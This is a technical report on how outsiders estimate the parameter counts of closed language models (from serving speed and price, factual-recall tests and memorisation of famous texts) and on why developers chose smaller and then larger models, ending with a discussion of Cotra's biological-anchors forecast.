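For most of the leading closed models, neither the total nor the active parameter count is public, so outsiders have to estimate them. They can observe a model's output speed, price, factual recall and benchmark scores. All of these depend partly on size, and researchers have tried to estimate size from each.

### Speed and price

To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so a larger model is slower on the same hardware. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives two formulas for a dense model that runs on one chip and answers short prompts:

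reading time = bytes per parameter × parameters / memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × requests in the batch / operations per second

The time per token is the longer of the reading time and the calculating time, because the chip can do both at once. With few simultaneous requests, reading takes longer. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second. If one chip had room for the whole model, it would therefore need 42 milliseconds per token, which is 24 tokens a second.

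Operators split large models across several chips. This divides the reading time but adds communication delays, which grow with the number of chips and layers. Erdil's approximations give Llama 3 70B a maximum speed of about 236 tokens a second, on about 26 chips. Excluding one provider that makes its own chips, the fastest in 2024 served it at about 150 tokens a second.

The theory predicts a model's speed to within a factor of two, but it is much less accurate for estimating size from speed. Doubling the parameters of Llama 3 70B without adding layers would lengthen the shortest possible time per token by only about 30%, because the operator could use more chips. An outsider who misjudges the achievable speed by 30% can therefore misjudge the size by a factor of two. For a mixture-of-experts model, the number of parameters read per token also depends on the batch, and lies between the active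 and total counts.

A provider can buy speed by running smaller batches on more chips, which makes each token more expensive. Price therefore adds information that speed alone doesn't give. In December 2024 Erdil used both, starting from these figures:

| Model | Output tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
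| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil assumed that an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3 an hour to use. At OpenAI's price of $10 per million tokens, each chip then has to produce 300,000 tokens an hour, or 83 a second across all users, to cover its cost. He used an internal Epoch AI model to find the combinations of speed and cost at which H200s could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. To run comfortably above 100 tokens a second at OpenAI's price, with some allowance for profit, GPT-4o had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Erdil took GPT-4 to have 1.8 trillion parameters, so he estimated that GPT-4o has around 200 billion. He warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

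Erdil's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rested on weaker evidence. A very well optimised system might have served even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's lower speed and higher price without losing money. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charges a substantial markup, which implies a smaller model, and noted that Sonnet hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context. From this he guessed that it had around 400 billion parameters.

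Both figures lean on the 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which OpenAI's technical report doesn't give. If GPT-4 was half that size, an eighth of it is about 110 billion. Several other things can make a model look larger or smaller than it is:

- The profit margin is unknown, and price follows size only loosely even where the size is public. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service? (2026)* compared large open-weight models and found that those with similar active parameter counts can have different prices. Many prices cluster near the developer's own, whatever the host's costs.
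- Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory traffic, so a model twice as large can run at the same speed.
- Batching spreads each read of the parameters over more users. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing (2026)* cites an experiment in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost by a factor of 2.6.
- In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. The large model then produces several tokens per read and looks smaller than it is.

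Anthropic sells Claude Opus 5 at two speeds. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the fast mode runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price. The same model would therefore look much smaller in fast mode if its size were estimated from speed, but larger if it were estimated from price.

Speed and cost can also suggest different relative sizes for two models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* listed nearly equal top speeds, 66 and 69 tokens a second. But at its cheapest setting, Claude cost almost three times as much per task ($2.37 against $0.82). The higher cost could reflect a larger model, a higher margin or longer answers.

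Response times can reveal more when combined with other output. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines them with the probability that some interfaces report for each token. Its size estimates for open models above 3 billion parameters were off by about 53% on average. None of those models had more than about 30 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that the method works on models a hundred times larger.

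### Factual recall

A model's size can also be estimated from what it knows, without assumptions about margins or hardware. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) is based on the idea that a model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning, so it can give the year only if it has stored it. According to earlier research, models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more rare facts should need more parameters.

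The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, with 200 in each. The largest group, 557 questions, comes from the public database Wikidata. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one example of their work. Six reference models, ranging from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the tiers. Each question goes into the first tier whose reference model can answer it, and the seventh tier is for questions that none of the six can answer. Gemini 3 Flash grades the answers, and a model's accuracy is its average score over the seven tiers.

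Li fits a straight line to the open models, whose sizes are known, with N as the total parameters in billions:

accuracy = α × log₁₀(N) + β

Solving for N gives an estimate for a closed model:

N = 10^((accuracy − β) / α)

In the revised version of the paper, the line rests on 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Its slope α is 0.159, so a tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The published estimates imply that β is about 0.242. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives

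(0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67, and 10^3.67 ≈ 4,700 billion parameters

Small differences in accuracy change the estimated size substantially. A gain of 4.8 percentage points, or about 63 more correct answers on the 1,311 questions in the revised test, doubles the estimate.

To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, with 72% of estimates within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. In the worst misses, a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model was estimated at about 490 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

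### The replication

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. The figure spread quickly online. Li credits two readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, with finding the main problem when they re-ran the analysis.

That version gave one point for a correct answer, none for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer. The paper stated that a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative tier score to zero. This mainly raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot and would otherwise have scored very low. The line became much flatter as a result, so ten extra percentage points of accuracy meant 4.8 times as many parameters, compared with 2.3 times if negative scores were kept. The strongest closed models lie beyond the top end of the line, where the difference is greatest.

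The two readers also judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong. Most of these asked about a person or place that shares its name with another. After removing the floor and the flawed questions, they got an estimate of about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. They presented this as evidence that the estimate depended heavily on the method, not as the model's true size.

In his reply, the paper's author agreed that no single figure was defensible. He had calculated GPT-5.5's size under several scoring rules, and had also tried fitting the line only to mixture-of-experts models:

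| Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | All open models | Only mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | cannot occur | 7.6 trillion | 10.4 trillion |
| Half a point | raised to zero | 8.3 trillion | 8.4 trillion |
| Half a point | kept | 3.1 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| One point | raised to zero | 8.8 trillion | 7.8 trillion |
| One point | kept | 1.9 trillion | 2.6 trillion |

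A better fit to the open models doesn't show which row is right. Removing the undisclosed floor made the fit worse, so choosing the best-fitting rule would have favoured the version that kept it. Li reports that changing the penalty barely affects the fit but can change the estimates by a factor of two or three.

The revised paper drops the penalty, removes 89 ambiguous questions and gives its results as ranges. The range is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 to 11.2 trillion for Claude Fable 5. Removing the penalty leaves fewer arbitrary choices, but it isn't neutral, because a model that declines to guess gets no more credit than one that answers wrongly.

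Refusals are a serious problem when estimating the size of Anthropic's models in particular. With reasoning switched off, the estimates for Claude Opus are 892 billion parameters for version 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the apparent shrinkage to the later versions refusing more often. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Estimates for models like these are better read as lower bounds.

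Reasoning can distort the estimate too. Letting models reason before answering raised their scores by 2.3 percentage points on average, but it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 17.3 points. Under the formula, that gain would make the model's estimated size twelve times as large.

For mixture-of-experts models, recall measures total size better than active size. Across 41 such models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while active parameters explained 41%. This makes sense if training stores facts across all the experts. Serving speed depends more on the active count, so recall and speed estimate somewhat different quantities. Dividing an estimate of active parameters by an estimate of total parameters would give an activation ratio, but it would include the errors of both estimates.

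### Lower bounds from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also measures memory, but without a quiz or a grader. The model is given fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and predicts the next word. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, so differences in recall should mainly reflect model size.

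The method compares an undisclosed model with 19 dense open models of known size. One calculation converts the undisclosed model's accuracy into a size, then halves it to be cautious. Another finds the largest dense model that the undisclosed model clearly beats. The larger result is the lower bound on the undisclosed model's size. In a test on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound never exceeded the true size, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of that size.

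| Closed model | Li's estimate and 90% band | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1 trillion) | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion (240 billion–2.5 trillion) | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (334 billion–3.4 trillion) | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (677 billion–6.9 trillion) | 111 billion |

The two columns are consistent, but the bounds are too low to narrow the bands much. The bounds are most useful for Anthropic's models, whose refusals lower their quiz results.

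Nikolić notes that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all get the same bound of 111 billion parameters, and suggests that OpenAI may have stopped increasing the size of its models. The evidence for this is weak, because all three bounds come from the comparison with dense models, which can only give the size of one of those models, here Cohere's Command A. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro gets the same bound although it has a trillion parameters, so GPT-5.4 could be that large too.

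Results from the two memory tests can move in opposite directions from one model to the next. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, Nikolić's bound rises from 35 to 49 billion parameters, while accuracy in Li's test falls from 54.3% to 47.1%, which cuts the estimated size by almost two-thirds. Refusals probably explain much of the fall in accuracy, but neither test can show whether the model grew.

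### Statements by executives

Sometimes a company's leader gives the number. Elon Musk, for example, said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters, and he was in a position to know. Executives also comment on competitors' models, but these remarks are much weaker evidence because executives don't usually have access to those models.

Disclosures like Musk's also allow a rare test of the other methods on closed models. Li estimates 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, about a third below Musk's figure. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which has about 1 trillion, Li estimates 606 billion. All three true or stated sizes fall within the 90% bands, but the top of each band is about ten times the bottom, so this is a weak test. Still, the results suggest that the method isn't wildly wrong for large closed models, at least for developers whose models rarely refuse.

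### Comparison with open models of similar score

A cruder method is to find an open model with a similar benchmark score and assume that the closed model is about the same size. For example, SemiAnalysis gave DeepSeek V3 a score of 94.1 on a composite of four benchmarks and GPT-4o a score of 95.5. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, so by this method GPT-4o would have about as many, more than three times the estimate from speed and price.

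Models of known size provide a check. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and three models with almost the same score have very different sizes:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1 trillion | 144.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 355 billion | 144.6 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 35 billion | 144.9 |

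Matching Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.5 Flash would understate Qwen3-Max's size by a factor of almost 30. The ECI scores are also uncertain by several points, which makes the matching less reliable.

The smaller models in the table are also newer, so the release date matters. An open model that matches a closed one usually comes out later, and its developer has had more time to learn how to get the same score from fewer parameters. In late May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag of open models since January at four months, or 8 ECI points. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which are harder to train for.

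The lag can be used to make a rough correction. One published estimate is that the size needed for a given score halves every 3.5 months, though Li finds that this doesn't hold for factual recall. At that rate, a closed model would be about 2.2 times as large as an open model that matches it four months later, and five to seven times as large as one that matches it 8 to 10 months later. The correction assumes that both developers were equally efficient at the same date, and there is no direct evidence for that.

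### What a time series of estimates can show

Different methods give quite different sizes for the same model. GPT-4o is one of the few that all of them cover:

| Method | GPT-4o's estimated total parameters |
|---|---|
| Speed and price (Erdil) | 200 billion (100–400 billion) |
| Factual recall (from its 65.4% accuracy in Li's test) | 390 billion (about 120 billion–1.2 trillion) |
| Recall of famous texts (Nikolić) | at least 111 billion |
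| Open model with a similar score (SemiAnalysis) | about 671 billion |

A series of estimates that mixes methods can therefore show growth that didn't happen. Going from 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o to 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 would be a 24-fold increase. Using factual recall for both models gives a 12-fold increase, so the change of method doubles the apparent growth.

Even with one method, only large changes in size can be detected reliably. Li's bands extend a factor of 3.2 above and below each estimate. If the errors for two models are independent, the ratio between their estimates is uncertain by a factor of about 5.2 in each direction. The largest open-weight model grew about 2.5-fold a year between DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K3. If closed models grew at the same rate, two models would have to be released nearly two years apart for their estimates to show the growth clearly.

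Including more models would average out some of the random error, but not the effect of the scoring rule. An error that doubled every estimate would leave the growth rate unchanged, but the floor in the first version of the recall test changed the slope. The same ten-point gain in accuracy would have counted as 4.8-fold growth with the floor and 2.3-fold without it. Refusals don't cancel out either, since they can increase from one version to the next.

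Errors in size also cause errors in other estimates. Thompson derives his first estimates of training tokens from estimated parameter counts and an assumed ratio between the two. If the estimated parameter count is twice the true value, the token estimate also doubles, and the estimate of training compute is four times too high. He cites Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters as an outside check on his figure for OpenAI's o1, but the passage he quotes is about GPT-4o.

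Anyone compiling a series must also avoid counting every release as a new base model. Li looks for shared origins by comparing wrong answers, because two separately trained models rarely produce the same false fact. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to 89% of the questions both got wrong, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as a post-training update. The share was under 10% for each step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which suggests new or heavily altered base models. These comparisons rest on few questions, only nine for the Opus pair, so they can suggest which releases to group together but can't prove it.

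The estimates are better at showing the general range, and they make it plausible that leading closed models in 2026 had between several hundred billion and several trillion total parameters, which overlaps with the largest open models. The upper end is the least certain because Li's line had only two reference sizes at or above a trillion parameters, about 1 trillion (Moonshot's K2.5 and K2.6) and 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek V4 Pro). Running the same questions on Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) and Qwen3.8-Max (2.4 trillion), which came out later, would show whether the line still holds at the sizes it gives for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

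## Why developers chose smaller models and then larger ones

With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Developers therefore choose a model's size largely by calculating costs, and the inputs to that calculation have changed several times since 2020.

### The best size for a training budget

Kaplan and colleagues found that the model size with the lowest loss for a given training compute grows as compute to the power 0.73, while the number of training tokens grows only as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model more than five times as large but train it on less than twice as much text. GPT-3 and Gopher fit this advice, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter.

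In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded instead that model size and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and analysed them in three ways, all of which implied this result. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each and noted which size had the lowest loss. To test the result, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

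Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's earlier result came partly from a poorly matched learning-rate schedule, which controls how strongly each training step changes the parameters. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's law and traced the difference to three other factors: the computation used by the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimiser settings that need to change with model size. After they corrected these, their results agreed closely with Chinchilla's.

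Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which became the usual rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this ratio as a calibration from real training runs, because it doesn't follow exactly from the fitted formula. The formula Hoffmann and colleagues published implies about 70 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected formula gives about 20.

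However, the ratio of tokens to parameters can differ from one training setup to another, since *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives it from two fitted coefficients. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports that the curve of loss against model size gets flatter around its lowest point as the compute budget grows. At large budgets, a developer can therefore miss the best size by a fair amount with little increase in loss.

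### Adding the cost of serving

The Chinchilla rule minimises the cost of training alone. A model that many people use also needs compute for every token it reads or writes afterwards:

lifetime compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served

The factor for serving is 2 because it needs only the forward pass.

Suppose a developer has 6 × 10^24 FLOP for training. At 20 tokens per parameter, training takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, so

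N = √(6 × 10^24 / 120) ≈ 2.24 × 10^11

or 224 billion parameters, with 4.5 trillion training tokens. A model of half that size trained on twice the text costs the same to train and half as much to serve. Its loss is slightly higher. The corrected formula from Besiroglu and colleagues, with D for training tokens, is

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

This gives 1.9208 for the larger model and 1.9246 for the smaller one, a penalty of 0.2%. The developer can remove the penalty by training for longer. By the calculations of the blog Educating Silicon, a model of half the optimal size reaches the same loss with 2.5 times the tokens and about a quarter more training compute. The lifetime costs of the three options, in units of 10^24 FLOP, are:

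| Tokens served | 224 billion parameters, 4.5 trillion training tokens | 112 billion, 8.9 trillion (loss 0.2% higher) | 112 billion, 11.2 trillion (about equal loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 6.4 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 10 trillion | 10.5 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| 100 trillion | 50.7 | 28.4 | 29.9 |

The equally good small model becomes the cheaper choice after about 7 trillion served tokens.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, solved the same problem for many combinations of quality and demand. In one example, a developer expects to serve 10 trillion tokens and wants a model as good as a Chinchilla-style one with 30 billion parameters. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text would cut total compute by 28%.

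That calculation assumes that small models keep improving when they are overtrained, meaning trained far beyond the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. Sardana and colleagues tested this with 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, though only the smallest model was trained that long. The extra tokens helped less than formulas fitted to ordinary ratios predict. Their fit to all 47 models puts the penalty in the example above at about 1% instead of 0.2%. That fit is unreliable for models this large, since it also puts the best size for the budget several times higher than 224 billion, but it suggests that 0.2% is optimistic.

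Counting operations also understates how much money a smaller model saves. A chip generating text spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, and Sardana and colleagues assume that it reaches 1% of its peak speed, compared with 50% in training. Under these assumptions, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model that serves 2 trillion tokens uses 1.3% more compute than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest model of that quality.

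Developers trained models for longer. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 model of the same size on 15 trillion. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to mid-2025, bringing recent models to about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Some of that rise comes from the move to mixture-of-experts models. Trinity Large was trained on about 1,300 tokens per active parameter but only 42 per total parameter. The Chinchilla ratio comes from dense models, so comparing it with tokens per active parameter overstates how overtrained mixture-of-experts models are. Large dense models stayed much closer to that ratio. Epoch AI lists 26 tokens per parameter for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and 96 for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, both from June 2024.

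### Distillation, reasoning and synthetic data

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman compared the race for more parameters to the old race for faster processor clocks, which had hit a dead end (The Decoder, *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*). Models then shrank, which Erdil attributes mainly to the surge in demand after GPT-4 and the switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's. He also cites three techniques that favour small models.

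The first is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the output of a larger "teacher". *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, examines a version in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that came next. The students and teachers had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training only when the student's training budget was below a limit that rises with the student's size, and only when the teacher already existed or had other uses. Students sometimes did worse when their teacher was stronger.

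Distillation can make released models smaller without shrinking the largest model a company trains. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. If a company releases only the distilled model, anyone tracking public releases would wrongly conclude that the company had started training smaller models.

Reasoning models make speed more valuable because they may write many tokens that the user never sees. If a model generates 100 tokens a second and ten are hidden for each visible one, the user sees only about nine a second. Epoch AI found in 2025 that answers to benchmark questions were getting longer. It also estimates that the achievable speed of a dense model falls with the square root of its size, so a model a quarter as large can run about twice as fast. The pressure for speed has probably increased since then. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June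 2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them.

A small model can also make several attempts for the price of one attempt by a large model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added this to the Chinchilla calculation. They fixed one budget for training and another for answering, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct. With the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one attempt, a 7-billion-parameter model can make ten. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

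1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

Roberts and colleagues fitted their formula to 106 models and found that the best model is much smaller, and trained on far more text per parameter, than Chinchilla's rule recommends. They then trained such models, which did better than Chinchilla-style ones at the same answering budget, both before and after fine-tuning on example answers. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The scoring also assumes that someone can recognise the correct attempt, which is realistic for code with automatic tests but not for an essay.

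Synthetic data is text that a model writes or rewrites for training. It lets a developer use more compute on each training token instead of on a larger model, and it supplies some of the extra text that overtraining needs. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists recent techniques from open models, including using a language model to rephrase texts on knowledge and mathematics, which worked better than repeating the originals. This is evidence that the technique helps, but not that it caused any developer to choose a smaller model.

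### Why sizes grew again

Mixture-of-experts designs weakened the link between total size and lifetime compute, because both terms of the lifetime formula depend on active parameters. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, fewer than half of the 224 billion in the dense example above. Moonshot AI says that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. The company attributes this gain to changes in architecture, training and data together, so the figure doesn't show how much came from sparsity.

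The extra experts still take up memory, which is why newer hardware matters. Moonshot AI's advice to run K3 on at least 64 linked accelerators would have been hard for most providers to follow when eight-chip servers were the norm. Faster memory helps too. Epoch AI estimates that the speed of a dense model grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Because speed also falls with the square root of a model's size, doubling the bandwidth allows a model about 1.6 times as large to run at the same speed.

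A shortage of text would favour larger models as well. Educating Silicon calculates that a model of twice the optimal size needs only 57% of the tokens to reach the same loss, but takes 15% more training compute. A developer with more chips than good text might accept that trade. At the largest sizes, it becomes hard to find as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule requires. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens.

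Erdil also expected large inference budgets to favour larger models, which seems to contradict Roberts and colleagues. He argued that a small model may lose track of a long task or miss complex patterns, so it gains less from extra computation. Which view holds depends on whether the small model can solve the problem at all. Ten attempts help if each has a 20% chance of success, but not if the chance is zero. Repeated attempts were enough on the simple tasks that Roberts and colleagues used. The growing share of medium and large models in OpenRouter's traffic suggests that many paying users have harder tasks, or at least prefer a stronger model.

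Erdil saw a limit to this. He calculated that 2024 hardware could serve a model with 100 trillion parameters for about $3,000 per million output tokens, close to the cost of hiring a person for some tasks. He guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters and more reasoning would be more competitive. The largest open-weight models of 2026 are in that range.

Reinforcement learning gives developers reasons to choose both larger and smaller models. It rewards successful attempts, so a model that hardly ever succeeds has little to learn from. If a small model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of one success. A larger model that succeeds once in twenty needs only 14, so training it on that problem takes less compute unless each attempt uses about 50 times as much. When both models can solve a problem fairly often, the smaller one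 uses less compute to generate attempts.

Some evidence suggests that heavy overtraining makes later training harder. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that it can leave models less adaptable, and warns that efforts to shrink models are likely to make this worse. Roberts and colleagues saw the same difficulty, but their small overtrained models still performed better. Both results concern fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI says that K3's training particularly emphasized long, difficult tasks, which fits the idea that such training benefits from a large base model, but the company doesn't say that this is why it chose K3's size.

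### Erdil's two forecasts

In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, which he took to have 1.8 trillion. He expected them in the first half of 2025 and named GPT-5 and Claude 4 as examples. Neither developer has published a size, so the forecast can't be scored on the models he had in mind. The closest models with known or stated sizes point against it:

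| Model | Date | Total parameters | Above 1.8 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 trillion (Musk's figure) | yes |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 billion | no |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 billion | no |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | no |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3 trillion (Musk's figure) | yes |

Only two of the five models exceed the threshold, and they share a base model. If we counted base models instead, one of four would exceed it. This is a poor sample of the frontier because it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Scout was only one of the Llama 4 models. The threshold is also uncertain. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* cites an estimate of about 1 trillion parameters for GPT-4. With that threshold, Kimi K2 would also pass, and the count would be three of five.

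Estimates for closed models don't resolve the question. For Claude Opus 4.5, a successor to Claude 4, the 90% band of Li's factual-recall estimate spans the threshold. Based on disclosed sizes alone, the forecast looks wrong, or at least early, because the first open-weight model above 1.8 trillion parameters was K3, in July 2026, a year after the end of Erdil's window.

His second forecast was a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the new generation appeared. If that period began in the first half of 2025, the forecast comes due in the first half of 2028. It is holding so far among open-weight models, where the largest size grew 2.7-fold between Kimi K2 in July 2025 and November 2026. At that pace, the largest size would grow about ninefold in three years, which is close enough to the limit that one more very large release could change the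 result.

Musk's statements about xAI's models suggest slower growth. tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7* reports his July 2026 plans for models with 1.5 and 2.1 trillion parameters, both smaller than Grok 4. The planned Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, twice as many as Grok 4, while a tenfold increase over Grok 4 would require 30 trillion.

Disclosed sizes will be enough to test the second forecast for open-weight models, but probably not for closed ones. Size estimates based on factual recall are so imprecise that if they showed fourfold growth by 2028, the true change could be anything from slight shrinkage to about twentyfold growth.

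## How well parameter counts predict capability

Parameter counts predict capability less well than they did in 2022, when forecasters could reasonably use model size as a rough guide to it. Villalobos and colleagues studied model sizes partly because scaling laws relate them to performance. They warned that scaling could slow if a shortage of memory kept models from growing far beyond a trillion parameters. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, according to Kaliaperumal's *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). Four years later, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 69% with 3.8 billion, about one forty-sixth as many.

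### Biological anchors, a forecast that used size

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the best-known forecast that uses model size as an input. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model and when somebody could afford it. A transformative model is one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Model size matters because larger models cost more to train. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* explains the method for general readers and stresses that it should be used to bound the date rather than pinpoint it.

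Cotra started from computation, not size. She guessed that a transformative model running at human speed would use about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. To turn this into a parameter count she needed two more ranges. Ordinary neural networks do between 1 and 100 operations per parameter in each forward pass, and 0.1 to 10 passes a second seemed enough to keep up with human speech and reactions. Multiplying the ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so

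10^16 / (0.1 to 1,000) = 10^13 to 10^17 parameters

She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, or 300 trillion, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain. The count then entered the formula for training compute:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per second, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H is the "horizon", roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether the model did well. Cotra's median ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on the horizon, and she called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

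Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundredth of Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model and less than a third of the bottom of her range. Yet Kaliaperumal considers it competitive with the best closed models, and it solves 93.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. This doesn't refute Cotra's forecast, because K3 isn't transformative in her sense, and she expected much simpler models to be useful for tasks such as routine programming.

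Cotra expected developers to aim for more computation per parameter, since a model with fewer parameters needs less data. This assumption has clearly failed for the largest open models, because mixture-of-experts designs do less computation per parameter. K3 uses 208 billion operations per token, or 0.07 per parameter, which is less than a tenth of her lower limit. At that ratio and ten passes a second, a model using 10^16 FLOP per second would have more than 10^16 parameters, about 45 times her central estimate. She did mention Google's GShard as a design that breaks the usual ratio.

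The forecast's headline date, in the 2050s, now looks too late to most people in the field. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that need less compute for the same result. Cotra had assumed progress of roughly 30% a year, based mainly on a study of image classifiers, and said she had spent less time on this input than on the others. Later data suggest a threefold gain each year, which over five years compounds to 65 times the gain she assumed.

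*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute required was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Today's model sizes can't show whether she did, because strong models would be smaller than she expected either if the requirement was always lower than her estimate or if her initial estimate was right but the requirement fell faster than she predicted.

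Cotra now works at METR, a group that tests AI models, and bases her forecasts on the length of the tasks that models can complete. She has still underestimated progress using this measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she reports that her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering soon looked much too conservative.

### Smaller models with the same score

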